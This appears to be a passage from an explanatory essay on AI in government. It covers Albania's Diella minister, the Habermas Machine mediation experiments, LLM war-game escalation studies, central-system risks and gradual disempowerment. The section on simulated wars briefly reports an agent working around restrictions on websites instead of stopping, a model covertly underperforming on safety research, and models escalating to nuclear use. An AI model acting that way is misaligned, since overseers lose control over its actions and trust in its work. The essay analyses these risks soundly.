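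In Diella's first year, prosecutors also investigated the agency that developed it over alleged bid-rigging, an irony noted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of favouring a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged its director and deputy director but had not indicted them by August. The suspect contracts did not include Diella's development.

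The case therefore offers no evidence about how well an AI would govern. It does show that a government can call a machine a minister without giving it the power of one, and that the people who run the machine may need to be watched as closely as the officials it was meant to replace.

### A machine that mediates

AI has done better in a role with no authority. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published experiments in *Science* on the Habermas Machine, a system they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that legitimate laws come from free discussion among equals.

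Small groups of people in Britain each wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's view. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a draft. The participants then criticised this draft, and the system wrote new versions that took their objections into account.

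More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. When researchers compared the machine with human mediators, who were members of the public rather than professionals, participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. The process also raised agreement within the groups by about eight percentage points. The revised statements gave dissenters a good deal of weight, so the machine wasn't simply restating the majority's opinion. A trial with a more representative sample of about 200 people produced similar results.

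However, the machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that a new tram line will be free, it may write a statement that expresses their view well but repeats the mistake. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether people with something to lose would accept a statement written by the machine, because the result didn't affect any of the participants.

AI mediation has since been used in real communities. In early 2025, the area around Bowling Green, Kentucky, held a public discussion on a website, and language models from Google's Jigsaw unit organised and summarised what people wrote. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. More than half the ideas had at least 80% support. But the participants were volunteers, and people agree more easily that a town needs better restaurants than on who should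 pay for a road.

Using AI might also discourage people from taking part. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany for a 2025 study and found them less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it. They also expected such a discussion to be of lower quality.

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which several contributors want AI to support debate without replacing it. Serge Sharoff, for example, suggests that language models could help people turn everyday experience into arguments that officials will recognise, because public debate favours those who know the right vocabulary. Francesco Veri and colleagues test whether models can hold a consistent view of the arguments and weigh trade-offs as people do.

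These projects give some support to using a general system as an adviser. In each one, people could reject the machine's summary, so the projects don't show that the same machine could safely make the decision.

### Simulated wars

Language models have made decisions of war and peace only in simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had a single model play all eight imaginary countries in each simulation. Every turn, each country chose from a list of 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

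All five models in the study tended to escalate, often through arms races, even from a peaceful start. Nuclear strikes were rare and came mainly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. The researchers also found sudden escalations hard to predict.

Newer models have not been obviously more peaceful. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of them. None of the models surrendered, even when losing badly.

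It is unclear how far these results apply outside a game. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may respond as though the exercise were fiction, and it does not face the consequences of a real war. Including nuclear war in the list of actions may make it seem like a normal option. People also escalate in war games, so a study without human players can't show that models escalate more.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared AI models with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses agreed with the experts' on many broad questions but differed on particular actions. The models also behaved much the same when researchers described all the simulated players as pacifists, which suggests that they are poor at simulating how people's beliefs affect their decisions.

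The simulations are more relevant to a world where rival states all rely on AI than to one with a single superintelligence, which would have no rival of equal power to fight. They are evidence against the idea that replacing every country's leader with a copy of the same model would bring peace.

Today's agents can also be unreliable outside simulations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

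### What a single system adds to the risk

A single system might make fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced and still be more dangerous, because it can make the same mistake everywhere at once. Suppose 100 districts face the same decision. If officials in each district decide separately, with a 5% chance of error, about five districts will get it wrong. A central machine with a 1% chance of error does better on average, but when it is wrong, it is wrong in all 100 districts. If it makes 100 such decisions over ten years, there is a 63% chance that it will make at least one mistake that affects every district.

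When only five districts fail, the other 95 can help them recover. Rost notes that separate governments also leave more room for experiment. The operators of a central system, however, can correct a mistake everywhere at once. Australia could have stopped Robodebt with one order in 2016, but its government didn't give one for nearly three years.

People may also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths that can turn into bowel cancer. The four Polish centres in the study had introduced an AI to point out these growths. Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in only 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes may explain part of the fall. But pilots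 have the same problem with autopilots, and airlines make them practise flying by hand.

Officials would face the same problem. If a machine wrote every budget for 20 years, a treasury could still employ people to approve the budgets, but none of them would ever have written one. Governments could keep some work for people, as airlines do, but decisions would be slower or worse as a result.

Another risk is that somebody captures the system. A corrupt official who wants to rig 50 contracts has to interfere with each one, while someone who controls a central system may need to change only one number. Suppose a machine scores two bids for a road:

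| | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 70% | Total if price counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 90 | 50 | 78 | 74 |
| Firm B | 70 | 90 | 76 | 78 |

Either weighting is defensible, so a friend of Firm B could make the change without attracting attention. The machine would then apply the new weighting correctly to every road in the country. A *New York Times* report carried by Alfapress describes a similar worry about Diella, that someone could program it to ignore certain evidence of corruption or to use inaccurate data. According to Koha, the agency under investigation controls Diella along with much of the government's other digital infrastructure.

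Capture can be legal. In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) argues that when a company such as Anthropic writes the principles its models must follow, it makes political choices for people who had no say in them. Abiri proposes having citizens draft an AI constitution through public hearings and assemblies, and requiring developers to use it when training any leading model in that country. This would make the principles public and give people a way to argue about them. But clear principles don't reveal how a model reached a particular decision, as Abiri acknowledges about constitutions written by companies, so citizens would need another way to check whether the model had followed them.

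The most serious risk is that nobody can reverse the decision. Australia could refund money, but it couldn't bring back people whose families told the royal commission that the debts had contributed to their suicides.

The decision to delegate can also become irreversible. Politicians can take power back from a central bank, but a government that has dismissed its experts and rebuilt every office around one system may have the legal right to take power back and still be unable to. This makes each of the other risks worse, because officials who have lost the skill to spot mistakes can't correct them, and whoever has captured the system has a strong incentive to keep it running.

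### Losing control without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people might lose control even if nobody ever installs a ruler. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, £60 billion of it from taxes on wages. A general strike would soon force it to listen. If AI then does most of the work, taxes on wages might bring in £5 billion and taxes on AI companies the rest. The government could then ignore a strike by its citizens but not a threat from a few companies to move abroad. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove another check, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

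Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that depend less on people could use their wealth to influence laws, while AI systems that produce most news and entertainment could make the changes seem natural. Each step might be sensible, since companies and countries that refused to use AI would fall behind their rivals. After enough steps, people might no longer be able to change course, even if no machine had seized power or disobeyed anyone.

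This argument is a problem for both visions of the future. A world of many specialised tools could gradually move in this direction if the tools together replaced enough human work, even if people still controlled each one. Some advocates of a singleton would say that only a central authority could stop the race. But giving a machine that authority would keep people in power only if they could take it back.

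One reply is that people don't need to be economically useful to have political power. Pensioners pay relatively little tax on wages and rarely fight in wars, yet democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has also remained a democracy despite its enormous oil income. These examples are encouraging, but neither shows what would happen if a state needed hardly anyone. Pensioners live among workers who have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and Norway was already a stable democracy that still needed its workers when it found oil.

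Another reply is that if engineers solve alignment, people can use their own AI systems to resist. A citizen's AI could read every new law and explain how it would affect her, and AI advisers could warn voters about the process long before it was complete. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition may still push people towards choices that none of them wants. The example of the ten states supports them, since each state knew what was happening and still did better by polluting. But those states had no authority above them that could impose a fine. Voters inside a single country have a government that can, and while they still have power they could tax AI companies, share out the proceeds and reserve certain jobs in courts and armies for people. They would find it much harder to make other countries do the same.
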